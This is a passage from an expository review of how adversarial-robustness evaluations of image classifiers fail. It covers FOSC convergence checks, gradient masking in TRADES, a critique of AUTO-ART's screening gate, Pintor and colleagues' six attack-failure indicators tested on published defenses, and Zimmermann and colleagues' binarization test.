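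For an image with two pixels, a budget of 0.03 and a gradient of (3, −1), the largest possible gain is 0.03 × (3 + 1) = 0.12. A perturbation of (0.03, −0.03) achieves all of it, so FOSC is zero. A perturbation of (0.03, 0.01) achieves only 0.08, which leaves a FOSC of 0.04, and the attack should still lower the second pixel. The gradient is equally large in both cases. An attack that has converged at the edge of its budget can still have a large gradient, which is why Wang and colleagues reject the plain gradient norm as a measure of convergence.

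To test the measure, they attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by FOSC. The network's accuracy on a group fell roughly linearly as the group's FOSC fell. But FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the saturated ballot readers would get a perfect score. An evaluator therefore needs to check for zero gradients as well.

### Masking by chance in TRADES

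FOSC has since helped explain a fault in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that penalizes a model if its output changes when an attack perturbs the input. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some training runs produce models with masked gradients. The accuracy of these models is disproportionately higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

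FOSC spiked during these runs, so PGD was ending at points where, according to the gradient, the loss could still increase substantially. This is expected on a rough loss surface, where the gradient changes direction from step to step. Overestimation was more likely with small batches, high learning rates, a low weight on the robustness penalty and a large number of classes. Some runs recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold, which smooths the surface again.

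Nobody designed these models to mask their gradients, and the training method has a good reputation. But masking appears in some runs and not in others, so evaluators have to check each trained model, even if earlier models trained with the same method were sound.

### AUTO-ART's screening gate

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, builds a gradient check into a larger testing framework. Before the compute-intensive attacks begin, a "pre-screening gate" checks for masked gradients and estimates robustness from how well the model's internal features separate the classes. The gradient check takes about three seconds on a large CIFAR-10 model, compared with 90 minutes for AutoAttack. Talluri reports that the gate detects masking in 92% of cases.

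The framework calls its main masking signal FOSC, but the formula is different:

(1/|X|) Σ ‖∇ₓL(f(x), y)‖₂

AUTO-ART averages the gradient norm over a set of images and treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of gradient masking. Wang and colleagues rejected this kind of measure. It doesn't take into account a perturbation or a budget, so it can't measure whether an attack has converged. A model whose gradients have vanished, which is one of the best-known forms of masking, scores zero and passes this check.

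A large gradient is also weak evidence of masking. It means that small changes to the input can change the loss a lot, which is normal for a model that isn't robust. Guesmi and Shafique took a median gradient norm of 1.67 as a sign of healthy gradients, although it is almost 17 times AUTO-ART's threshold. Their images were larger and their models different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, which is also a reason to doubt a fixed threshold.

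Talluri ran the gate on ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The average norm rises as robustness falls, with small exceptions, from 0.04–0.05 for the two most robust models to 0.14 for the least robust. The gate flagged the two least robust models, which have robust accuracies of 60.27% and 43.21%. Talluri takes their low accuracy as consistent with unreliable gradients. However, masking makes a model look more robust than it is, and these accuracies already come from AutoAttack. A large gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, like the one in the TRADES study, would have been evidence of masking, but Talluri doesn't report one. The simplest explanation is that the gate detected low robustness rather than masking, in which case both flags are false alarms.

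The 92% figure comes from a separate set of twelve configurations that Talluri describes as known to have masked gradients, of which the gate caught eleven. There are several reasons not to expect the same rate elsewhere:

- Talluri chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach at least 92% on these same twelve configurations. The result therefore shows that a threshold can be fitted to them, not that it works on new models.
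- Twelve cases are very few. Talluri's 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 100%, and even that doesn't allow for the choice of threshold.
- The paper doesn't list the configurations, so readers can't tell which kinds of masking they cover.
- The detection rate says nothing about false alarms. A gate that flagged every model would have caught all twelve.

The full gate caught 92% of the masked configurations, compared with 75% for the gradient norm alone and 67% for the gate without it. The gradient norm seems to add something on these twelve cases, but the paper is inconsistent about what the full gate contains. By its definition, the gate requires two of three measures to exceed their thresholds: the gradient norm, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and the gradient's sensitivity to noise. The experiment that removes one component at a time replaces noise sensitivity with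 the feature-separation score. The abstract also says that the gate is right about 92% of the configurations it flags, which is different from catching 92% of the masked ones.

Models trained with TRADES would provide a fairer test. Some training runs produce models with masked gradients and others don't, and the gap between a model's accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack shows which kind it is. A pass/fail check with a threshold fixed in advance would have to tell the two kinds apart, and the results would include both its false alarms and its misses.

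## Checks on the course of the attack

An attack can have accurate gradients and still fail because it takes too few steps, works on the wrong model or discards its best result. To detect these faults, an evaluator needs a record of the attack path (the sequence of perturbed images the attack tries) and the loss at each image. Pintor and colleagues base their other four indicators, I3 to I6, on such records. Each indicator is 0 or 1 for each image, and I3, I4 and I5 point to faults in particular steps of their generalized attack algorithm.

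### Silent success

The algorithm returns the best perturbation from the whole run, but many implementations return the last one. Indicator I3, "silent success", is 1 if the returned image doesn't fool the model but another image on the path does.

Suppose an attack tries to lower the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means the model is wrong. Over five steps, the margin is 1.5, 0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The attack found adversarial examples at steps three and four, but the model classifies the image from step five correctly. A program that returns only the last image therefore records the attack as a failure and counts the original image towards the model's robust accuracy.

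I3 is the only one of the six indicators that comes with proof, because the attack's path contains an adversarial example. The evaluator can count that image as a successful attack without running another attack, unless the defense is randomized, in which case a single success may be luck.

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe this fault, which they found in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. Together the libraries had about 12,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of how many people use them. The researchers recommend re-evaluating every defense tested with the faulty code once the libraries have fixed it.

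AutoAttack has a related fault. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image. This doesn't affect the result when the attack runs directly on the defended model, because the attack has already failed on that image. But in a transfer attack, a perturbed image that failed on the substitute model might still have fooled the defended model, and the evaluator never tests it.

At least one of the four libraries, Torchattacks, still has the original fault. The PGD code in its current documentation takes a step, projects the result, repeats this ten times by default and returns the last image. The code already runs the model on every image except the last to compute the loss, so keeping track of the best one would take only one more run. The Foolbox documentation lists settings for PGD's step size, number of steps and random start, but none for returning the best image. This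 doesn't show what the Foolbox code does by default.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared attack implementations from six libraries, including these four. The paper states that many implementations "typically return only the last sample". In 2025, Cinà and colleagues made the same point about many libraries. These remarks are general, so they don't settle whether CleverHans and ART have fixed their code.

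The repair is easy to automate. Pintor and colleagues suggest wrapping the attack in a function that keeps the best image. AttackBench wraps the model instead, which works without editing the attack's code because every image the attack tries has to pass through the model. The wrapper saves the best adversarial example and counts forward and backward passes. Once the attack has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no further progress.

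Cinà and colleagues also found faults that I3 can't detect. Some are crashes, such as an indexing error in Torchattacks' version of the DeepFool attack, and users will notice those. Different default settings are easier to overlook. ART's version of APGD, which had the very low optimality score mentioned earlier, restarts from five random points, while the original uses one. The restarts used up the benchmark's allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets, so the low score partly reflects that limit. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which uses a different loss by default, scored 97%.

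### Incomplete optimization

An attack that stops while its loss is still falling has too few steps or too small a step size. Indicator I4, "incomplete optimization", detects this fault from the loss curve. Tramèr and colleagues had already found it in published evaluations that ran PGD for only seven or ten steps.

The raw curve can jump up and down, so Pintor and colleagues replace it with a cumulative minimum. At each step i, L̂ᵢ is the lowest loss the attack has reached so far. This curve can only fall or stay level. They then compute how much of the total fall happened in the last k of the n steps:

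D(x) = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋ₖ| / (maxᵢ L̂ᵢ − minᵢ L̂ᵢ)

I4 is 1 if D(x), the share of the curve's total fall that occurs in the last k steps, reaches a threshold μ. The paper sets k = 10 and μ = 1%. Suppose the curve starts at 5.0, is at 1.2 ten steps before the end and finishes at 1.0. It falls by 4.0 in total and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, so D is 5% and I4 is 1. The evaluator should then increase the number of steps or the step size and repeat the attack.

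In slides on an earlier version of the work, Pintor and colleagues used two other measures of the loss curve. The "break-point angle" measured whether the curve fell steeply and then leveled off, as expected. The other measure summed all increases in the loss to detect an attack that was jumping around. The 2022 paper dropped both. The cumulative minimum ignores temporary increases, and I2 checks separately for a noisy loss.

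To choose the threshold, Pintor and colleagues computed the average D over ten images for each of nine models. They disregarded the two models with unstable losses, because convergence means little there. Three of the remaining attacks had clearly not converged, averaging 7%, 17% and 100%. The other four averaged less than 0.3%. They set the threshold at 1%, near the bottom of this gap, because they consider a missed fault much worse than a false alarm. But they tested the indicators on the same models, so the gap may be narrower for other models.

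Even in this set, I4 seems to have flagged a sound evaluation. For an undefended network, D averaged 0.28% with a standard deviation of 0.78%, which is only possible if D was above 1% for at least one of the ten images. The flag would have been harmless, since PGD fooled this network on every test image. I4 depends on the loss, not on whether the attack has succeeded, so an evaluator can ignore it for images on which the attack has already fooled the network.

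The fixed window of ten steps causes problems for very short and very long attacks. With exactly ten steps, the window covers the whole run, so D is 100% if the attack makes any progress. With seven steps, the formula fails because no point lies ten steps before the end. In a long attack whose loss falls at a constant rate, D is 10/n after n steps. At 2,000 steps that is 0.5%, so the attack passes the check even though its loss is still falling as fast as at the start. A window that grows with the length of the attack would avoid this.

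An attack that makes no progress also passes this check, so I1 has to detect that case. If the gradient is zero from the start, the curve is flat and D is 0/0. Pintor and colleagues evidently count this as zero, since they report a D of zero for a model with vanished gradients.

The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix also differs slightly from the formula. It divides by the range of the raw loss, so a temporary spike makes D smaller. If the loss in the example above had jumped to 25 early in the attack, D would have been about 0.8% and I4 would not have fired.

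### Transfer failure

Some defenses contain a part that an attack can't easily optimize against, such as JPEG compression or a detector that rejects suspicious images. Evaluators sometimes leave this part out, attack the remaining model (the surrogate θ̂), and then test the resulting images on the complete defense (the target θ). Indicator I5, "transfer failure", is 1 if the final image fools the surrogate but not the target.

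I5 could help with the noise-based detector that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The original attack fooled the classifier but not the detector. I5 fires if the evaluator treats the classifier alone as the surrogate and the classifier with its detector as the target. The fix is to attack the complete defense, with a loss or a surrogate that accounts for every part.

Pintor and colleagues note that whether an attack is really adaptive had mostly been a matter of judgment. I5 replaces part of that judgment with a measurement, but it misses some failures. It is 0 if the attack fails on the surrogate too. It is also 0 if the evaluator attacks the complete defense directly with a poor loss, because the surrogate and the target are then the same model.

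I5 can also be 1 when the defense is robust. Adversarial examples made for an undefended network will often fail on an adversarially trained one, and I5 will be 1 for every image where this happens. This warning is correct, because a transfer attack alone is a poor way to evaluate that network, but a better attack may lower its accuracy only a little.

The appendix adds that I5 fires only if no image on the attack's path fools the target, which is the complete defense. If the attack found an image that fools the target but did not return it, I3 applies instead.

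### Unconstrained attack failure

An attack can also get stuck in a flat region or a poor local minimum. Pintor and colleagues detect this by rerunning the attack without a perturbation budget, since it should then always succeed. Indicator I6, "unconstrained attack failure", is 1 if the attack still doesn't find an adversarial example.

This can catch gradients that vanish partway through an attack, which I1 misses. On the ballot reader trained with ambiguous marks, PGD failed on most images even when the budget permitted any image, so I6 would almost certainly have fired on a sample of ten.

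In the appendix, the unconstrained attack skips the projection. The projection also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, so without it the attack can use values outside that range, which no image file could store. This makes it easier for the attack to succeed, so passing the test is weaker evidence that the attack works.

I6 can also fire because the attack is too short. In the original evaluation of the ensemble defense, PGD took ten steps of 0.003, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.03. This was already within the budget of 0.031, so removing the budget made no difference. The attack needed more steps rather than a new loss, which is a good reason to check I4 first.

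AttackBench similarly measures how often each attack in a library succeeds when the perturbation can be any size. On the CIFAR-10 models, the best attacks succeeded on 100% of images. Foolbox's version of the Brendel & Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between correct and incorrect predictions, succeeded on between 38% and 43%, depending on the norm, and ART's version of DeepFool succeeded on 84.9%. Since the best attacks always fooled the same models, the failures came from these two attacks, their code or their settings rather than from the models.

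If the cause is a bad local minimum, the evaluator has to change the loss. For instance, a defense may have an extra "rejected" class for suspicious inputs, and an attack can get trapped there. A better loss would steer the attack away from that class as well as from the correct one.

### The order of the checks

Pintor and colleagues combine the six indicators into a protocol:

1. Choose the model, the attack, its settings and the number of test images.
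2. Before the attack, compute I1 and I2 on a small random sample. Repair any fault that appears on even one image, because it could make the whole attack useless.
3. Run the attack on all the test images.
4. Check I3, I4 and I5. Make the corresponding repairs and repeat the attack on the affected images.
5. If these indicators are silent but the attack is still failing, compute I6 on a small random sample. If it fires on even one image, change the loss.

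The samples consist of ten images. I3 and I4 take almost no extra computation, since they need only a record of the attack that the evaluator has already run. I5 also requires running the images through the complete defense. I6 requires a new attack, so the protocol leaves it until last and limits it to a sample.

The repairs differ in how much work they leave for a person:

| Indicator | Repair | Can software do it? |
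|---|---|---|
| I1, unavailable gradients | BPDA | Partly |
| I2, unstable predictions | EoT | Partly |
| I3, silent success | Return the best image | Yes |
| I4, incomplete optimization | More steps or a larger step size | Mostly |
| I5, transfer failure | Attack the complete defense | Rarely |
| I6, unconstrained attack failure | Change the loss | Rarely |

Only the answers for I3, I5 and I6 come directly from Pintor and colleagues. The others depend on the defense. Software can apply BPDA with the identity function, but that function approximates some components poorly. Someone also has to decide which random changes EoT should average over. Adding steps is easier, and APGD already adjusts its step size.

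Fixing the failures that I5 and I6 detect requires understanding how the defense works, and Pintor and colleagues leave automating these fixes to future work. The language-model agents mentioned earlier, which broke some published defenses, suggest that software can now do part of this work. For most defenses, though, the indicators show only that the attack needs redesigning, and a person still has to redesign it.

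### Attacks that pass every check

The method assumes that the attack follows gradients, but the kind of change the attack makes doesn't matter much. Pintor and colleagues also applied the indicators to malware detectors and to a model that recognizes spoken words, with only a small change to I2 for one of the malware detectors.

I3 and I4 suit gradient-free attacks less well. I3 still makes sense, because any search can find an adversarial example and then lose it, but I4 can be misleading. The Square Attack, for instance, may try thousands of random changes and keep only those that help. It can easily go ten queries without an improvement long before it has finished, and then D would be zero and I4 would not fire.

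Gradient-based attacks can also pass all six checks and still miss adversarial examples. Suppose PGD attacks an image directly on the complete defense. The gradient is not zero and the loss is stable nearby, so the attack doesn't trigger I1 or I2. It settles at a point where the model is still correct, and no earlier point was any better, so it doesn't trigger I3 or I4. It can't trigger I5 because there is no surrogate, and it doesn't trigger I6 because it easily succeeds with an unlimited budget. An adversarial example may still exist elsewhere within the original budget, and PGD would have found it from a different starting point or with a different loss.

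Pintor and colleagues accept this limit, and they warn against concluding from six silent indicators that no stronger attack would lower the accuracy further.

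## What the six indicators found

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven published defenses. They chose six because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong, which let them test whether the indicators would have caught known errors. Nobody had yet found a flaw in the evaluation of the seventh, deep neural rejection.

For each defense, they reproduced the original attack on 100 test images and noted which indicators fired, using only ten images for I1, I2 and I6. They then made the repairs the indicators pointed to and reran the attack. For comparison, they ran APGD with two losses: cross-entropy, which uses the model's probabilities, and the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which uses the raw scores. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 models and, according to the main text, 0.5 for MNIST.

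| Defense | How it works | Indicators on the original attack | Robust accuracy, original → repaired | Lower of the two APGD results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Trains the model to be extremely confident | I1, I6 | 95% → 1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | I2, I3, I4, I6 | 67% → 9% | 28% |
| Input transformations | Changes each image at random | I2, I3, I4 | 32% → 0% | 12% |
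| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree | I4, I6 | 48% → 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Detects inputs around which the model's decision changes unusually | I4, I5, I6 | 77% → 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | Compresses each image first | I1, then I5 | 74% → 1% | 51% |
| Deep neural rejection | Adds a class for suspicious inputs | I4, I6 | 75% → 3% | 2% |

Counting the APGD runs, 17 attacks left robust accuracy at least ten points above the lowest figure for the same defense, and at least one indicator fired on each of them. The indicators missed only small overestimates. None fired when APGD with cross-entropy left 3% robust accuracy on Turning a Weakness into a Strength, although the repaired attack left 1%.

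On four of the seven defenses, one of the two APGD runs in the last column came within two points of the repaired attack or beat it. An evaluator who did both APGD runs and kept the lower figure would therefore have found the problem without the indicators. The indicators made a bigger difference on k-winners-take-all, input transformations and JPEG compression.

Two further models served as controls, and no indicator fired on either in the main results. PGD with 100 steps of size 0.03 left 0% accuracy on an undefended network and 48% on an adversarially trained one. The undefended network is an easy control, because an attack that always succeeds can't overstate robustness. The adversarially trained model, a more informative control, appears to be the "Robustness library" entry on RobustBench, where its best known robust accuracy is 49.25%, so the 48% looks sound.

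### Defensive distillation: one loss fails, another works

In defensive distillation, as in the ballot readers, a saturated softmax leaves the cross-entropy loss without a usable gradient. The reproduced attack took 50 steps of size 0.01, and the model kept 95% accuracy. I1 fired because the gradient was unusable. I6 fired on all ten images because a larger budget does not help an attack that has no gradient to follow.

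APGD is a more modern attack, but with the cross-entropy loss it gave an even more misleading result, leaving accuracy at 99%. APGD adjusts its step size, which doesn't help when the gradient gives no direction to step in. With the DLR loss, the same algorithm reduced accuracy to 0%, because that loss bypasses the softmax.

The listed remedy for I1 is BPDA, but the repair here was to compute the loss from the logits, which left robust accuracy at 1%. No indicator fired on the repaired attack, yet the DLR run shows that the one surviving image also had an adversarial example.

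The main text gives a budget of 0.5 for MNIST, but the appendix gives 0.3 for this defense. The 0.3 figure seems more likely, since the appendix lists it with the other settings of the original attack. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image solid gray, so no classifier could have kept 95% accuracy.

### k-winners-take-all: warnings that remain after the repair

A k-winners-take-all network keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and discards the rest. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs the network keeps, so the loss can change abruptly. Pintor and colleagues attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and measured 67% robust accuracy.

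Four of the six indicators fired. I2 detected the unstable loss on all ten images. I3 fired on 23% of images. If that percentage refers to all 100 images, returning the best point would have lowered the accuracy to 44% without a new attack. I4 fired on 11% of images, and I6 fired on four of ten.

The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 copies of the image, each perturbed with random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255. It also took more steps and returned the best point it found. Accuracy fell to 9%. The two APGD runs, which did no averaging, left accuracy at 35% and 28%, and I2 fired on all ten images in both.

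After the repair, I4 still fired on 6% of images and I6 on two of ten. Pintor and colleagues took this to mean that more steps or more averaging would lower the accuracy further. They were probably right, because they used the k-winners-take-all implementation from Tramèr and colleagues, whose own adaptive attack left 0.16% accuracy according to RobustBench. RobustBench's figure is for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which is probably the same model, although Pintor and colleagues don't name the network.

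### Detectors and the choice of loss

The DLR loss worked against distillation but failed against both defenses that reject suspicious inputs. On Turning a Weakness into a Strength, APGD with DLR left accuracy at 68% because it couldn't get around the rejection, while APGD with cross-entropy left it at 3%. On deep neural rejection, accuracy was 20% with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. The deep neural rejection model gives nearly equal scores to inputs unlike its training data. DLR divides by a difference between scores, so its denominator became extremely small and the loss saturated.

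I6 was the only indicator that fired on these two DLR runs, so the other five missed both faults. It fired on seven of ten images for the first defense and on two of ten for the second.

The original attacks on these defenses used a version of PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign, so they took small steps wherever the gradient was small. Restoring the sign and doubling the number of steps to 100 fixed the attack on Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The attack on deep neural rejection needed more steps and a loss that steered it away from the rejection class.

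Deep neural rejection is the only one of the seven cases where the indicators exposed an error that wasn't already known. Some of the same researchers, including Sotgiu, Demontis and Biggio, had also designed this defense. Knowing how it worked must have made the repair easier for them than it would be for an outsider.

### JPEG compression and some inconsistencies

The JPEG defense has a step with no usable derivative, so a direct attack triggered I1 and left accuracy at 85%. Its designers had instead attacked the undefended network with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The resulting images barely cross the decision boundary and often fail to fool a different model. Transferring them to the defended model left accuracy at 74% and triggered I5. The tested model also had a "reverse sigmoid" layer, which another group had designed to mislead people trying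 to copy a model, so these results aren't for JPEG compression alone.

The text gives the repaired accuracy as 0.01%, but the results table gives it as the fraction 0.01, or 1%. The table must be right, because accuracy on 100 images can't fall between 0% and 1%.

In an earlier draft, visible in a copy of the paper with tracked changes, the repaired attack left robust accuracy at 46% and an indicator was still active. Pintor and colleagues took this to mean that a better BPDA stand-in might improve the result. The final attack, which also approximates the reverse sigmoid, left robust accuracy at 1%. This is good evidence for taking a remaining indicator seriously, and better than the main results, because the warning came before the stronger attack.

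The text and the table also disagree about ensemble diversity. According to the text, the ten-step attack against it triggered I5 "since the attack is not reaching convergence", but that is the definition of I4, and the table shows I4 firing on every image. The appendix agrees with the table, so the text has the wrong indicator number.

Other inconsistencies are harder to resolve:

- **Input transformations:** I4 fired on 90% of images in the main results. But in the appendix, the share of the loss reduction in the last ten steps averages only 0.6% over ten images. If nine of the ten had reached the 1% threshold, the average would be at least 0.9%.
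- **JPEG transfer attacks:** I5 can fire only if the full defense still classifies the image correctly, so its rate shouldn't exceed the robust accuracy. It does in all three transfer runs, for example 85% against 70%. The percentages may count only images that fooled the undefended network.

None of this changes which evaluations were flawed, but it is a reason not to read much into the exact percentages.

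### How the thresholds were set

Only I2 and I4 need a threshold. For I2, Pintor and colleagues averaged the relative change in the loss over ten images for each of the nine models. The two models with unstable losses were far from the rest:

| Model | Average relative change in loss |
|---|---|
| Input transformations | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 41% |
| JPEG compression | 3.1% |
| Undefended network | 2.2% |
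| The other five | Below 1% |

They set the threshold at 10% and report that any value up to 30% would have given the same answers. The corresponding range for I4, described earlier, is much narrower.

The tracked changes include a deleted sentence in which the researchers said they had chosen the I2 threshold "by observing the empirical results of our work", and a similar deleted sentence about I4. The published appendix describes the same procedure less directly. Because the researchers fitted the two thresholds to the same models, the seven repairs are a weak test of those thresholds, though they do test the diagnosis that each indicator suggests.

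### Malware and speech

The appendix applies the indicators, with the same thresholds, to three models outside image recognition. One is MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs as malicious or benign from their raw bytes. The attack changes the structure of the file without changing what the program does. Of 100 malicious programs that MalConv detected before the attack, it still detected 26 afterwards.

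I1 fired, I3 fired on 12% of the attacks, and I6 fired on three of ten. Pintor and colleagues recommend replacing the derivative of the model's final sigmoid and returning the best point the attack found, but they don't report a result with these fixes. The I3 figure can be used to estimate it roughly. If 12 of the 100 attacks had succeeded and then lost their result, correct code would have left robust accuracy at about 14%.

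The Android malware detector, Drebin, is a linear model, and the attack may only add objects to an app. The detector caught 58% of the malware when the attack could add up to five objects, and none when it could add up to 25. No indicator fired in either case. This is reasonable because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack can always use it to find the most effective additions. The 58% is therefore probably close to the true value.

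No indicator fired on the speech model either. The model distinguishes "up", "down", "left" and "right" with 99% accuracy. The researchers altered the spectrograms with PGD, converted them back to sound and ran the sound through the model again, and accuracy was 0%. This shows that the method can run on audio, but like the test on the undefended image network, it couldn't have revealed an overestimate because accuracy was already 0%.

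### Were the warnings about robust models correct?

The most disputable result concerns six well-regarded defenses. Pintor and colleagues ran both versions of APGD on each, and I6 fired every time because the attack sometimes failed to fool the model even with no limit on the perturbation. They conclude that "all these evaluations are unreliable", although elsewhere in the paper they say only that the robustness claims "might be". They repaired the attacks on the seven earlier defenses but not on these six, so they didn't find out whether the six are less robust than claimed.

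Five of the six models came from RobustBench, which records both the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy achieved by any known attack. The warnings can therefore be checked against the leaderboard as of April 2026, more than three years later. All five defenses use adversarial training or a closely related method. Carmon et al. added unlabeled images, Sehwag et al. pruned the network, Wu et al. perturbed the weights during training, Ding et al. varied the perturbation budget for each image, and Rebuffi et al. augmented the training data.

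| Defense | Images on which I6 fired, of 10 (cross-entropy / DLR) | Robust accuracy in the experiment (cross-entropy / DLR) | AutoAttack on RobustBench | Best known on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 4 / 3 | 59% / 55% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| Sehwag | 4 / 4 | 62% / 57% | 57.14% | 57.14% |
| Wu | 4 / 3 | 62% / 59% | 60.04% | 60.04% |
| Ding | 2 / 2 | 47% / 49% | 41.44% | 41.44% |
| Rebuffi, five models | 4 / 5 | 64% / 65% | 56.66–66.58% | 56.66–66.56% |
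| Stutz | 10 / 10 | 90% / 90% | not listed | not listed |

No recorded attack has lowered the AutoAttack figure for the first four models, or for a second model by Wu's group, whose figure is 56.17%. The largest drop for any of Rebuffi's models is 0.06 percentage points, and it came from the original evaluation, which added one more attack to AutoAttack. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that adding the same attack lowered the robust accuracy of its own adversarially trained models by only 0.01 to 0.02 points.

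A figure could also stay the same because nobody tried to lower it, but these models are well known, and RobustBench lists large drops for other defenses. A defense that adds a neural differential equation to a network by Rebuffi's group fell from 71.28% to 64.20% after attackers transferred adversarial examples from the original network. MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94% under APGD with BPDA. If the five flagged models had comparable weaknesses, someone would probably have found at least one by now.

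So I would be wrong to dismiss I6 as malfunctioning, but its warnings about these five models look like false alarms.

I6 correctly detected that the attack failed without a budget, but that failure was barely relevant to the figure at 8/255. An attack with no budget may have to move far from the original image and can get stuck among images unlike anything in the training data, while an attack at 8/255 only has to search a small region around the original.

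The settings may also have contributed. I6 didn't fire on the adversarially trained control, where plain PGD could take 100 steps of 0.03, enough to cross the whole range of pixel values three times. APGD normally bases the size of its first step on the budget, which gives no usable value when the budget is infinite. The paper doesn't explain what step size was used instead.

The warnings were right in a weaker sense, since neither APGD run was the best possible attack. Sehwag's model had a robust accuracy of 62% under cross-entropy and 57% under DLR, so cross-entropy missed adversarial examples for at least five of the 100 images. Ding's model had 47% and 49% in the experiment but has 41.44% on RobustBench. That difference could be due to chance in a sample of 100 images, though AutoAttack's additional attacks may explain some of it. These gaps are a good reason to run more than one attack,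 but they are much smaller than the drops in robust accuracy in the first experiment.

The number of images on which I6 fires doesn't distinguish the two situations. I6 fired on two of ten images for Ding's model and on two of ten for the DLR attack on deep neural rejection, where a better attack lowered the accuracy from 20% to 2%. An evaluator who sees I6 fire therefore has to try another attack before drawing a conclusion about the model.

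The sixth defense, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), rejects any input on which the model has low confidence. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) explains that training pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all classes as the perturbation approaches the budget. An ordinary attack can easily get stuck where the probabilities are equal. I6 fired on all ten images with both losses, and here the warning was probably correct, because the 90% figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a suitable attack.

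But that criticism applies to the APGD runs, not to the defense's original evaluation. Stutz and colleagues had already replaced the standard loss with an objective based on the model's confidence in a wrong answer, which their attack maximized. The attack accepted a step only if it improved this objective, and it returned the best point from the whole run, which also avoids the fault that I3 detects.

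These judgments affect the paper's broader claim that most of the evaluations it analyzed were flawed. Indicators fired on 14 of the 18 models, including the controls and those in the appendix. Without the five probable false alarms, the total falls to nine, and the researchers had selected six of those nine because their evaluations were already known to be wrong.

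## The binarization test: planting an adversarial example

When one of the six indicators fires, the evaluator knows that something went wrong in the attack, but not whether there was an adversarial example to find. The binarization test removes this uncertainty by modifying the defense so that every tested image has one. If the original attack still fails to find it, the model's robustness can't be the reason.

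The modification has to be large enough to create an adversarial example, but small enough to preserve the real defense's obstacles to the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore replace only the network's last layer.

### Building the two-class model

A typical image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written f*, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes one logit per class as a weighted sum of those features. The unusual parts of a defense, such as a rounding step or a random transformation, are mostly in the feature extractor, so the test keeps it unchanged and replaces only the last layer. The new layer has only two classes, and the evaluator trains a separate one for each test image x_c.

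The training data for this layer are noisy copies of that one image, in two sets:

X_i = {x_c} ∪ {N_i random points x̂ with d(x_c, x̂) < ξε}

X_b = {N_b random points x̂ with d(x_c, x̂) = ε}

Here d is the distance that defines the budget ε. The inner points in X_i lie well within the budget, and the boundary points in X_b lie exactly at its edge. The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets the gap between them. The picture's content no longer matters, because both classes consist of copies of the same picture.

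For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw the inner points and the boundary points.
2. Run all of them through f* and store their features.
3. Train a linear layer g that puts the inner points in class 0 and the boundary points in class 1. If it can't classify every point correctly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the weights of g so that its logits cover roughly the same range as those of the original model.
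5. Combine the two parts into a new classifier, h(x) = g(f*(x)).
6. Run the original attack on h, starting from x_c and with the original budget. Record whether it finds a permitted image that h puts in class 1.
7. Try random perturbations on h as well, and record whether any of them succeeds.

The original attack's test score, or ASR, is the share of images on which it succeeds. The R-ASR is the share on which random perturbations succeed.

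Rescaling the logits matters because some attacks fail only when the logits are very large or very small. The ballot readers' logits of about ±49, for example, made the gradient vanish. A newly trained layer might produce logits near ±2 on the same features, which would bring the gradient back, and an attack that fails against the real model would pass the test. Multiplying both logits by the same positive number restores the original range without changing which is larger, so h classifies every point as before.

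The test needs a new classifier for every image, but preparing it takes fairly little computation because only one small linear layer has to be trained. With the 999 inner points and one boundary point that Zimmermann and colleagues mostly used, the feature extractor has to process 1,001 images, including the original. The attack then takes about as long as it did in the original evaluation.

### Why an adversarial example must exist

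After step 3, h puts x_c in class 0 and every boundary point in class 1. Each boundary point is at distance ε from x_c, which the budget permits, so each one is an adversarial example for x_c. This guarantee requires no theory about neural networks, and anyone can check it by running x_c and a boundary point through h.

This argument depends only on how x_c and one boundary point are classified. The other inner points make the planted example hard to find. Without them, the new layer could assign almost every point except x_c to class 1, and even a very weak attack would succeed.

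The formulas omit the condition that the planted point must be a valid image. An implementation should clip the point's pixel values to the valid range before computing the features. Otherwise, an attack that stays within that range could miss the planted point only because the point lies outside it.

Perfect separation in step 3 is usually easy to achieve. A linear layer can separate one point from a thousand others unless that point lies inside the region the others enclose, which is unlikely in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all for one of their thirteen defenses. They attribute this to that defense's randomness, which gives the same image different features each time.

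Randomness also weakens the guarantee, because h may put a planted point in class 1 on one run and class 0 on the next. For randomized defenses, an evaluator should therefore classify the point several times before attributing a miss to the attack.

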